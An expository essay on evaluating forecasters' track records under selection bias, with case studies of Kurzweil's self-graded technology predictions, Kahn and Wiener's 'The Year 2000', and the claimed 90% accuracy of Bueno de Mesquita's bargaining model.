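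The same method works for Brier scores, because each missing score lies between 0 and 1. If the consultant averages 0.10 on the 50 forecasts she shows, her complete score lies between 0.083 and 0.25. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. These limits apply only to her score on the complete record. Judging how much of that score was due to luck requires the sample sizes discussed earlier.

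### When nobody knows how many forecasts there were

The limits are useless without N. The forecaster may have made any number of other forecasts, so the lower limit approaches zero and the upper limit approaches 100%.

A reasonable guess about N is not enough, because even a small suspicion of selection greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the newsletter writer made only the ten forecasts on the page, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the writer picked them from twenty. The probability of seeing this page is then 0.9 × 0.028 + 0.1 × 0.983 = 0.124 for a 70% forecaster and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.588 = 0.060 for a coin-flipper. The ratio is about 2, compared with about 29 if the page were known to be complete. Even if the reader is 99% sure that the page is complete, the ratio is only 5.5.

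Ten straight hits are so rare in a complete record of ten predictions, especially a coin-flipper's, that a reader who sees them has more reason to suspect selection. A perfect record therefore needs better proof of completeness than a mediocre one. Other evidence may help the reader estimate N, the total number of predictions made. For example, someone who has written a weekly column for five years and usually ends it with a prediction has made about two hundred.

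Forecasters can also select their evidence by choosing when a record starts and stops. Mlodinow (2009) points out that a hundred coin tosses will contain a run of at least six heads or six tails more than 75% of the time. Someone who makes a hundred yes-or-no forecasts by flipping a coin has about a 4% chance of getting ten in a row right somewhere among them, about 45 times the chance of getting ten forecasts right that were picked in advance. If a forecaster advertises results "since March", the earlier forecasts are worth checking too.

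### Many forecasters

If 1,024 people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by flipping a coin, on average one will get all ten right. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

In 2010 Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winners of eight World Cup matches by choosing between boxes of food. Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* puts the odds of calling eight coin tosses correctly at one in 256, and adds that thousands of pundits and millions of other people made predictions about the tournament. If a thousand pundits had each picked eight winners by tossing a coin, about four would have got all eight right.

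A streak is still evidence of skill when the field is large. If every record is complete, ten straight hits are 29 times as likely from any given 70% forecaster as from any given coin-flipper. But in a large field, a streak of some sort was likely to turn up even if nobody had any skill, so a reader who hears about a forecaster because of his streak has to start from how common skill is in the whole field. If 100 of the 1,024 are 70% forecasters, someone with ten straight hits has about a 76% chance of being one of them. If only ten are, the chance is about 22%. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same streak if one thinks many people are skilled at, say, stock-picking and the other thinks hardly anyone is.

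People who disagree about a forecaster's skill could settle much of the disagreement by counting only the forecasts made after the streak that drew their attention. Someone who forecasts by flipping a coin is no more likely to get the next ten right than the first ten.

The mailing swindle described at the beginning produces a large field on purpose. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that the market will rise this week and half that it will fall. He drops the 512 who received the wrong prediction and divides the rest in the same way the next week. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received only correct predictions. Among 1,024 independent coin-flippers, there might be none who is right all ten times, but the swindler is certain to produce exactly one perfect record.

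A flawless forecaster would have sent the same ten letters as a swindler, so the recipient has to judge by which kind of sender is more common. Flawless forecasters who write to strangers are very rare, so swindlers can outnumber them without being common.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

The forecasts discussed so far were selected because they came true. Journalists and the public often select by event instead, looking up what forecasters said only after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call the result the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* mentions the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists who were tried for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each in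 2012, but Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Judging only the dramatic cases spoils even a proper score. Suppose that newspapers look up economists' Brier scores only in years when there is a recession. An economist who believes that the chance of a recession is p, and states q, expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)²

which is smallest when q = 1, whatever p is. The full Brier score has another term, (1 − p)q², for the years without a recession. That term is what discouraged her from exaggerating, and the newspapers have removed it. She now does best by announcing a certain recession every year.

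The general result, which Lerch and colleagues take from Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan, covers forecasts of a quantity such as inflation. If a judge multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best to multiply her honest probabilities by the same weight and rescale them to add up to one. If the judge counts only outcomes above some threshold, the forecaster does best to put all her probability above it.

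Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts zero, the long-run average. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it, a large exaggeration given that only 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64. The table gives each forecaster's average error.

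| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, top 5% only | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the outcomes that make the news. When the outcome was 2, most of that was usually luck, so the perfect forecaster will on average have predicted only 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist will have predicted 3.17 on average, which is 1.17 too high. If the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, the perfect forecaster is more accurate than the extremist on extreme outcomes too. The dilemma is worst in subjects where even the best forecasters can't predict much, and Lerch and colleagues suggest macroeconomics and earthquakes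 as examples.

They also tried it on real data, using four statistical models to forecast US economic growth and inflation in each quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. Across all quarters, the model whose estimates of trend and volatility could change over time performed best. On both proper scores they used, it beat a simpler model with fixed estimates when forecasting growth and inflation one and four quarters ahead.

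Lerch and colleagues then kept only the quarters with unusually low growth or unusually high inflation, about 10% of the total. For growth, the simple model now came first on every measure. In the four-quarter forecasts, the flexible model went from the best logarithmic score of the four to the worst. For inflation, the flexible model came third every time, and the winner on three of the four measures was a more complicated model that had lost to the simple one over the full period. Lerch and colleagues write that the simple model won for inflation too, but their figures show this on only one measure. Ten or eleven quarters are too few to rank four models reliably, so some of these changes in rank may be noise. But all four models also appeared to predict high inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, and it is hard to believe that they really did.

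The remedy is to judge forecasters on all the cases. In the simulation, proper scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes put the perfect forecaster back in first place. But these scores work poorly when extreme outcomes are very scarce, because they then favour whoever gave such outcomes the least probability.

Part of a record can still be evaluated fairly if it is selected by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened, as in a calibration curve. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with supermarket sales. For items that sold 1,234 in a day, even good forecasts will usually average less than 1,234, because the day's best sellers include many items that had a lucky day. At the other end, a forecaster who expected to sell a few of each item will have been too high on every item that sold none. The manager should instead take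 all the items forecast to sell about 1,000 and check whether they sold about 1,000 on average.

For an economist who predicted a crash, this means finding every year in which he gave a similar warning and counting how many of those warnings were followed by a crash. Tichy points out that without such a count a doomsayer has little to lose, because people forget his warning if the economy does well, and he gets television interviews and book sales if it collapses.

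### People who called the extreme outcome

Denrell and Fang use the same reasoning to argue that successful extreme predictions can be a sign of poor judgement. Imagine a hundred quarters, five of which bring an economic shock. A bold analyst predicts a shock in twenty quarters and catches three of the five. A cautious one predicts a shock in two quarters and catches one. If we count only the shocks each analyst caught, the bold one leads by three to one. But counting both false alarms and missed shocks, the bold analyst was wrong in nineteen quarters and the cautious one in five. As Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make bold calls, and prizes for the forecaster of the year could go to cranks.

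The field data in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists between mid-2002 and mid-2005. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and measured how often each economist had made a correspondingly extreme forecast. The correlation between that measure and the economist's average error was 0.53, so those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell adds that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate overall. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others.

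Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last survey studied. Sohn was one of the few to expect high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Three surveys are far too few to show whether Sohn was a good forecaster, but someone who read only the last would have had a very different opinion of him from someone who read all three.

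A hostile reviewer on the investment website Daily Speculations objects that the measure guarantees the result. An economist whose forecasts are often far from the average will catch more of the extreme outcomes and also make larger errors in ordinary quarters. The objection is partly right, but it nearly restates the finding, which is that catching extreme outcomes measures boldness as well as skill. The correlation also wasn't inevitable. The bold economists would have had smaller errors than their colleagues if they had mostly kept their extreme forecasts for the quarters that turned out to be extreme.

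A better objection is that the bold economists may have had reasons other than bad judgement. Denrell says that he and Fang chose the *Journal*'s panel because its members had no incentive to be optimistic, but they could still have had an incentive to stand out. Earlier research had suggested that professional forecasters have such an incentive, and *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) used the same newspaper's panel to investigate the question. An economist who exaggerates for publicity might give excellent advice in private. His published success would be no better as evidence of skill, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of bad judgement.

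### Whether silence is evidence

A reader of a curated record may suspect the worst about what it leaves out. In separate work published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave this suspicion a theoretical basis. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost.

Suppose five forecasters have hit rates of 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and clients pay according to the hit rate they expect. If all five keep quiet, clients will expect the average, 60%. The forecasters at 65% and 70% can then earn more by publishing their records. The average of the remaining three is 55%, so the one at 60% publishes too. The average of the last two is 52.5%, so the one at 55% also publishes. Only the worst forecaster has nothing to gain by publishing, and clients correctly infer that the forecaster without a published record is the worst.

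Real forecasters can dispute the argument's assumptions that publishing is free, that every forecaster has a record and is allowed to show it, and that clients draw the sceptical conclusion.

Forecasters who don't publish a record can reply that keeping one is costly. Suppose that each percentage point is worth £1,000 in fees and that compiling and checking a record costs £7,000. The forecasters at 70% and 65% still publish, but the one at 60% would gain only £5,000 by publishing and stays silent. The silent forecasters now average 55%, so silence is bad news but not disastrous. If the cost rises to £12,000, nobody publishes and silence is no longer evidence of a poor record. The strength of the reply depends on how much work the record takes. Logging a forecast on the day takes a couple of minutes. Reconstructing twenty years of remarks from old columns and broadcasts could take months,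 and a forecaster who hasn't done it may just have had more important work. The excuse is weaker if a competent outsider has offered to do it.

Forecasters who work for companies or governments may also have to keep their forecasts secret. If this applies regardless of how well they did, their silence is uninformative. If it applies to only some of them, silence is weak evidence of a bad record. Suppose 60% of forecasters with good records can't publish, the other 40% do, and nobody with a bad record publishes. Silence is then 0.6 times as likely from a good forecaster as from a bad one. Forecasters bound by secrecy can often still disclose something, such as the number of forecasts they made or a score calculated by an auditor whom the client trusts. They can also make public forecasts on other subjects. Secrecy is a poor explanation for a record in which only the successes have become public.

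The most widely applicable reason not to hold a missing record against a forecaster is that readers don't ask for one. Most audiences choose commentators because they are interesting or seem to know a lot, so a good forecaster has little to gain from publishing a score, and it may never have occurred to her. If 95% of good forecasters and 99% of bad ones have no public record, a good forecaster is 0.96 times as likely as a bad one to lack a record, so its absence is practically no evidence. A good forecaster would, however, be five times as likely as a bad one to publish a record. In such a field, it makes sense to give credit to people who publish complete records without thinking much worse of those who don't.

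These replies work better for a forecaster who has never claimed a good record than for one who advertises ten successes. The second forecaster has already looked through his forecasts, feels free to discuss some of them and expects his readers to care. He could usually add the number of forecasts he made in one sentence. On a strict reading of the Grossman and Milgrom argument, he would also have shown an eleventh hit if he had one. If he made twenty forecasts and those ten were his only hits, a coin-flipper would be nearly six times as likely as a 70% forecaster to produce that record. That reading is probably too strict, since people like round numbers and editors have limited space. But if he refuses to give the total when asked, an innocent explanation is harder to find.

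### What survives selection

Some forecasts remain good evidence even when a reader hears about them only because they came true. Suppose a seismologist predicts an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 on a particular stretch of coast in a particular week, and past earthquakes imply a chance of about 1 in 2,000. If the earthquake happens, the reader can multiply that chance by the number of similar forecasts anyone made. If ten research groups made five each, the chance that at least one would come true by luck was at most 50 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5%. This limit holds even if the groups copied one another. It also accounts for selection among both forecasts and forecasters, because it counts every attempt.

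If thousands of amateurs also post earthquake warnings online, the same success means much less, since 5,000 attempts at those odds would produce two or three lucky hits on average. The calculation therefore works only if the forecaster belongs to a small group that the reader could have listed in advance, the forecast is too specific to be stretched to cover a tremor two hundred miles away, and the probability doesn't come from the forecaster's own opinion of how surprising his success was. Few forecasts in politics or economics meet all three conditions. If a hundred columnists each name a different month for the next crash, every forecast is specific, but a crash in any of those months, which add up to more than eight years, would make one of them right.

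The forecast also has to be public from the start. Depositing a sealed envelope with a lawyer, or posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the text online, proves that someone wrote a forecast before the event, but not how many others they wrote. A swindler could deposit 1,024 envelopes with different forecasts and open only the one that turned out to be right.

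## Ray Kurzweil: a record graded by its author

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on optical scanners and speech recognition, has published dated predictions about technology in his books since 1990. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that in 2009 people would mostly use portable computers, wear some of them as jewellery, dictate most of their writing, and talk to foreigners over translating telephones.

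Anyone can count these predictions in the book, including the failures. The record is still curated in one respect, because the best-known figure for its accuracy comes from grades Kurzweil gave himself after he knew the outcomes.

### Kurzweil's own grades

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong to him. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reports Kurzweil's tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010): 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong, which Kurzweil said was tongue in cheek. Kurzweil added the first two groups to get 102 out of 108, or 94%.

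When Kurzweil (2010) published his full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he was counting 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, the figure his admirers quote. The recount lowered his score, so he doesn't seem to have done it to flatter himself.

"Essentially correct" covers predictions that Kurzweil thought would come true within the next couple of years. For example, he had predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. The machine he cites from that time ran at a little over one petaflop, but IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine that was due to start running in 2012.

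Predictions graded "partially correct" don't count towards the 86%, but they don't count as wrong either. Kurzweil gave this grade to his prediction that people would produce most text by dictation, which many graders would have called wrong. He conceded that people didn't, but justified the grade by saying that good dictation software for phones had come out in late 2009 and was catching on.

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has repeated the 86% figure as the score for 147 predictions that Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's". All 147 come from one book and concern one year, but a reader would take his description to mean a career record.

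### Other people's grades

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wasn't satisfied with the ratings he found online. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he used a list of 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

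Nine assessors took part. Some marked many more statements than others, and one marked all 172. Of their marks, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and giving each assessor equal weight changed these figures very little. A second group, recruited through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good works, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These are percentages of marks, not of predictions, so a statement that the assessors disagreed about can add to both the true and false percentages.

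In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. He randomized the order of the statements so that volunteers who stopped early wouldn't have marked only the opening pages. He told them to ignore how trivial a prediction was and to judge the world as it was before the pandemic. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the verdicts were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false".

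The lowest figure, 7%, comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when Diamandis cited it. That list draws on several books and covers several dates, so the 7% isn't comparable to scores for the 147 predictions about 2009. Luu attributes many of the failures to a habit of rounding up. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but Luu's figures put the annual increase at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

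| Graders | What they graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, full analysis | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, several dates | 7% |

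The first two rows count "essentially correct" as right, and the three rows for volunteers count "weakly true".

### Three predictions and their rival grades

Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used for many language pairs", and he graded this essentially correct. One company had launched a spoken Arabic translator for phones in June 2009, and another, Jibbigo, had launched a Spanish-English one in October and added more languages in 2010. Kurzweil acknowledges that people could dispute how common their use was. He was right if the technology only had to exist, but not if "commonly" and "many" have their usual meanings, because at the end of 2009 these apps were a few months old and covered very few languages.

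Kurzweil himself wasn't consistent about this. He had also predicted that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech in real time, and he graded that prediction simply "correct", citing the same Jibbigo app as evidence.

Kurzweil also wrote that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used", and graded this correct because manufacturers were already stacking layers in most image sensors and in chips with microscopic moving parts. Rennie says this is simply wrong and such chips were a niche product. They hardly differ on the facts, but they disagree about whether a technology is "commonly used" when it is standard in a few products and rare in the others. Rennie cites a 2008 forecast that three-dimensional chips would have about 25% of the memory market by 2015 and only about 6% of the rest. Kurzweil cites a forecast that one type of stacked chip would reach 6% of the whole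 market by the same year.

Kurzweil has a better case for his prediction about eyeglasses. He wrote that computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", with a tiny laser projecting the image onto the wearer's retina. When a critic called this false, Kurzweil replied that he had never said such displays would be common, and that US Army units had used retinal displays for several years. He is right about the wording, but someone who read the sentence in 1999, in a description of ordinary life, would probably have pictured civilians wearing them.

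Kurzweil reads that sentence literally but reads others loosely. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". To get close to a dozen, he counts the printer on a person's desk and points out that many devices contain more than one processor. Rennie objects in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil calls his critics' literal readings "myopic" but defends other predictions by insisting on their precise wording.

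### How much each disagreement matters

The rival graders divided the text into predictions differently, and the right way to divide it isn't obvious. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers recalls marking the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives Kurzweil one success and one failure, even though nothing new had happened to the roads, while counting them as a single prediction gives him only a failure.

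Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower the forecaster's score. In the 2019 exercise, the volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about feeling that a distant person is physically present, and marked all five false. One was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, and two others were about how people would use it. Because the technology didn't become widely available, Kurzweil was marked wrong three times for a single mistake.

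For 2009, however, splitting can't account for most of the gap between 86% and 42%. Armstrong's list has 25 more items than Kurzweil's. If all 25 came from splitting Kurzweil's predictions and all were failures, but Kurzweil's other grades stood, he would still have 127 out of 172, or 74%. His leniency about near misses doesn't explain much either. Counting his 12 "essentially correct" predictions as failures too would lower the score to 115 out of 172, or 67%. This calculation is rough, because Armstrong may also have merged some predictions. But it suggests that most of the disagreement is about predictions Kurzweil graded plainly "correct".

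Many of those contain words like "commonly", "routinely" or "typically". A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil calls a technology "common" once people can buy it, whereas most people would wait until seeing it was unsurprising. For instance, Kurzweil had predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images. He graded this correct while noting that most American mobile carriers didn't yet offer video calls. He could point to the millions of people on Skype, but he also cited Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010, after the period he was grading.

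None of the gradings gives extra credit for difficulty. Kurzweil got full marks for saying that "a satisfactory, all-encompassing tactile environment is not yet available", which hardly anyone would have disputed. In the 2019 exercise, his statement that the human underclass would continue to be an issue got the best average mark. Armstrong defends that statement because some people in 1999 expected technology to bring great social changes.

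Kurzweil also had inside knowledge of some of his subjects. For the first six of his ten predictions about disabled people, he cites products from companies he founded, including a reading machine for the blind that fits in a phone. He predicted a palm-sized reading machine and then brought one to market in 2008. That is a real success, but partly one of engineering, so it is weaker evidence of how well he can predict technologies that other people have to invent.

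### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil accuses his critics of choosing predictions selectively. He mentions one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil considered right. The complaint is fair, for the same reason that a newsletter writer's page of ten hits proves little. But it doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers worked from a list of all the predictions for 2009.

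Kurzweil also argues that his predictions looked wild when he made them. He writes that critics said he was off by decades or centuries, not just a few years. To check this, we would need to know what informed people expected in the late 1990s. For instance, Kurzweil recalls that mobile phones were scarce, expensive and unreliable when he predicted that telephone communication would be mainly wireless. But he also cites figures showing that mobile users outnumbered fixed-line users worldwide by 2002, three years after the book came out, so the prediction may have been less daring than he remembers.

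Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's first book, which admirers praise for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. The state had begun giving the terminals to telephone subscribers in 1981.

In Kurzweil's defense, a commenter on Armstrong's results argues that nobody could have predicted today's speech recognition and machine translation by extending the trends of 1999, and that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. Another reader remembered buying the book as a schoolboy and noting in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. A few dozen copies annotated like that, preferably by engineers, would show how much better Kurzweil did than his readers.

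Kurzweil also thinks it shouldn't matter much if a prediction comes true a few years late. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct. If the argument is about whether machines will ever pass the test, Kurzweil would have a good claim to have won it.

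Dates matter more for other purposes, including Kurzweil's own. He says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his products to suit the world as it would be when he finished them. Someone who relied on his book to launch a business that needed widespread speech translation by 2009 would have been in trouble.

He adds that he "specified" his predictions by decade rather than by year. It would have been reasonable to say in 1999 that "2009" meant any time from 2005 to 2014, and to grade the predictions after 2014. But if the grader chooses how much lateness to allow after seeing what happened, the score will tend to rise. This is because most of the predictions are that some technology will exist or spread, and that seldom reverses once it has happened. Some of his readers think his predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. If so, he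 was right about the direction of change but about ten years too early.

Finally, Kurzweil says that critics sometimes mark a prediction false because they don't know that a product exists. This is plausible, since Armstrong's volunteers were judging 2009 from memory about three years later, and few of them can have known about the army's retinal displays. One commenter suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many change their marks. This would probably help him with predictions that something would be "used" or "available", but not with the dictation software, where he and his critics agree about the facts. Assessors can also err in his favour, by remembering the smartphones of 2012 as if they were already around in 2009.

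### Why no calibration curve is possible

Even if everyone agreed on the grade for every prediction, we couldn't draw a calibration curve for Kurzweil, because he said that things would happen but did not say how probable they were.

Kurzweil didn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so any judgment of his calibration depends on the probabilities an outsider assigns. If we treat every prediction as an 85% forecast, he is almost perfectly calibrated by his own grades and badly overconfident by Armstrong's. If we treat them as 50% forecasts, he is far too cautious by his own grades and only slightly overconfident by Armstrong's. We also can't tell whether he was surer of the predictions that came true than of the ones that failed. He may have privately doubted that intelligent roads would arrive, but he described them in the same confident present tense as lighter laptops.

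### An independent panel

Another famous list of predictions had better graders than Kurzweil's. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. Muehlhauser (2016) describes how the panel graded it in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

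Eight people from industry and universities, with backgrounds in various sciences, rated each forecast independently. A rating of 1 meant a "truly remarkable" prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong", and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

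This settles some of the questions that make Kurzweil's record so hard to grade. The panel had no stake in the result, and nobody could change the number of forecasts by splitting sentences, because Kahn and Wiener had numbered them in 1967. Each forecast also had eight independent ratings, so we can see where the graders disagreed. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

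The panellists still differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened, so a different eight might have produced a different total. The pass mark was also strict. If seven panellists gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, even though nearly everyone thought it had come true. The scale also mixes accuracy with impressiveness, because a 1 and a 2 both mean that the forecast came true, but a 1 adds that it was impressive.

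Unlike Kurzweil, Kahn and Wiener indicated how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They called 25 other, less likely innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have put the main 100 above 83% and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He admits that the book is ambiguous. "A great likelihood" might have meant only 65 to 90%, which would make the overconfidence milder, and Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future".

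The panel couldn't establish how good a score of 45% is. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the chances of the same 100 innovations, so Muehlhauser has no baseline.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Kurzweil bases his predictions on the same kind of trend, and many of his predictions for 2009 are about computers and communication. A useful baseline for Kurzweil would therefore be a forecaster who extended the 1998 trends in computer prices and speeds by eleven years and made the obvious guesses about what people would do with the machines.

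## Bueno de Mesquita and the superforecasters: accuracy claims credited to intelligence agencies

Readers can check Kurzweil's grades against his book, but two other well-known accuracy figures depend on forecasts that intelligence agencies keep secret. One is the roughly 90% accuracy claimed for a mathematical model of bargaining built by the New York University political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. The other is the claim that superforecasters, the most accurate amateurs in a US government tournament, did 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

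### How the bargaining model works

The model needs an issue that fits on a line from 0 to 100, such as how far a government will open its oil industry to foreigners. Experts name everyone who wants to influence the decision and estimate three numbers for each of these players: the position he currently advocates, how much influence he could exert, and how much the issue matters to him, which Bueno de Mesquita calls salience. He explains in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011) that he doesn't ask the experts what will happen. The model works that out by taking the players in pairs. Player A compares what he can expect from challenging player B with what he can expect from leaving B alone. In the original version, which Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, sets out, the expected value of a challenge is

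(1 − S)W + S[PW + (1 − P)L]

where W and L are the values to A of winning and losing. S is B's salience, which serves as the probability that B resists, so a player who cares little about the issue will probably give in. P is the probability that A wins if B does resist, and it depends on their relative power and on the support each expects from others. The model makes this calculation for every pair, from both sides, and forecasts where on the line the decision will end up.

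### Where the 90% comes from

Bueno de Mesquita wrote in Cato Unbound that the CIA, academic specialists and others credit methods like his with about 90% accuracy. The NYU Alumni Magazine attributed the figure to "a declassified CIA audit". The figure goes back to Stanley Feder, who wrote about Bueno de Mesquita's model in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal. Bueno de Mesquita cites the article as Feder (1995).

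Feder was a user of the model, not an outside auditor. According to *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), he spent twenty years as a political analyst and National Intelligence Officer. He told Science News, for *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used the model well over a thousand times. As the client who saw the forecasts, he is a better witness than an admirer, but his testimony can't replace a list of those forecasts.

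Accounts differ on the number of forecasts. In an article from the Hoover Institution, Feder says "we" tested the model on "scores of issues" before the events happened. Bueno de Mesquita puts the number at more than 1,700. Both could be right, since an analyst can run a model many times without checking every forecast afterwards. But a reader can't tell how many forecasts anyone compared with the outcome, or who chose them.

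It is also unclear what counted as accurate, as Bueno de Mesquita himself admits, because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured it. Feder called a forecast "on target" if it was in the neighbourhood of the outcome and a bull's-eye if it was exactly right. The 90% is the share of forecasts on target, so it depends on how close a forecast had to be to count. If anything within 20 points counted, somebody who always forecast 50 would be on target whenever the outcome fell between 30 and 70.

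Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita accepts this but complains that Green left out the rest of Feder's results.

| | On target | Bull's-eye |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Analysts who supplied the inputs | about 90% | about 30% |

The model therefore had no advantage over the analysts on the measure that made it famous. The 90% figure mostly shows that well-informed people usually got the direction right on these questions. The case for the model is that it hit the bull's-eye twice as often as the analysts.

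That comparison may not have been fair to the analysts. Feder says in the Hoover Institution article that the agency's analyses, "even when they were right, were vague compared to the model's forecasts". An analyst who writes that a government will make limited concessions can hardly hit an exact point on a line, however well he understands the government. Officials who have a number in mind don't always write it down. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, military planners who put the chance of success at about 30% told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement. The model's precision counts in its favor, but in a fairer comparison the analysts would also have been asked for a point on the line.

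Feder also reported that whenever the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right. This can't be true of the on-target forecasts unless such disagreements were very rare. If the model had been right in every disagreement, it would have been on target more often than the analysts, but both were on target about 90% of the time. Feder probably meant disagreements over exactly where the outcome would fall.

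The Hoover Institution article also cites a study that examined 21 European Community decisions and put the probability that the predicted outcome occurred at 97%. The 97% can't be a simple hit rate, because 20 correct predictions out of 21 is 95% and 21 out of 21 is 100%.

### Whether the questions were easy

Philip Tetlock, who later led the Good Judgment Project, reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game* in *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009). He warned that luck alone will produce a few star pundits. In passages that Bueno de Mesquita quotes, Tetlock added that a 90% hit rate is no achievement for someone forecasting dry days in Phoenix, and that anyone can predict every war by predicting war all the time. But he also called Bueno de Mesquita "rare among social scientists in keeping score" and described his performance as impressive.

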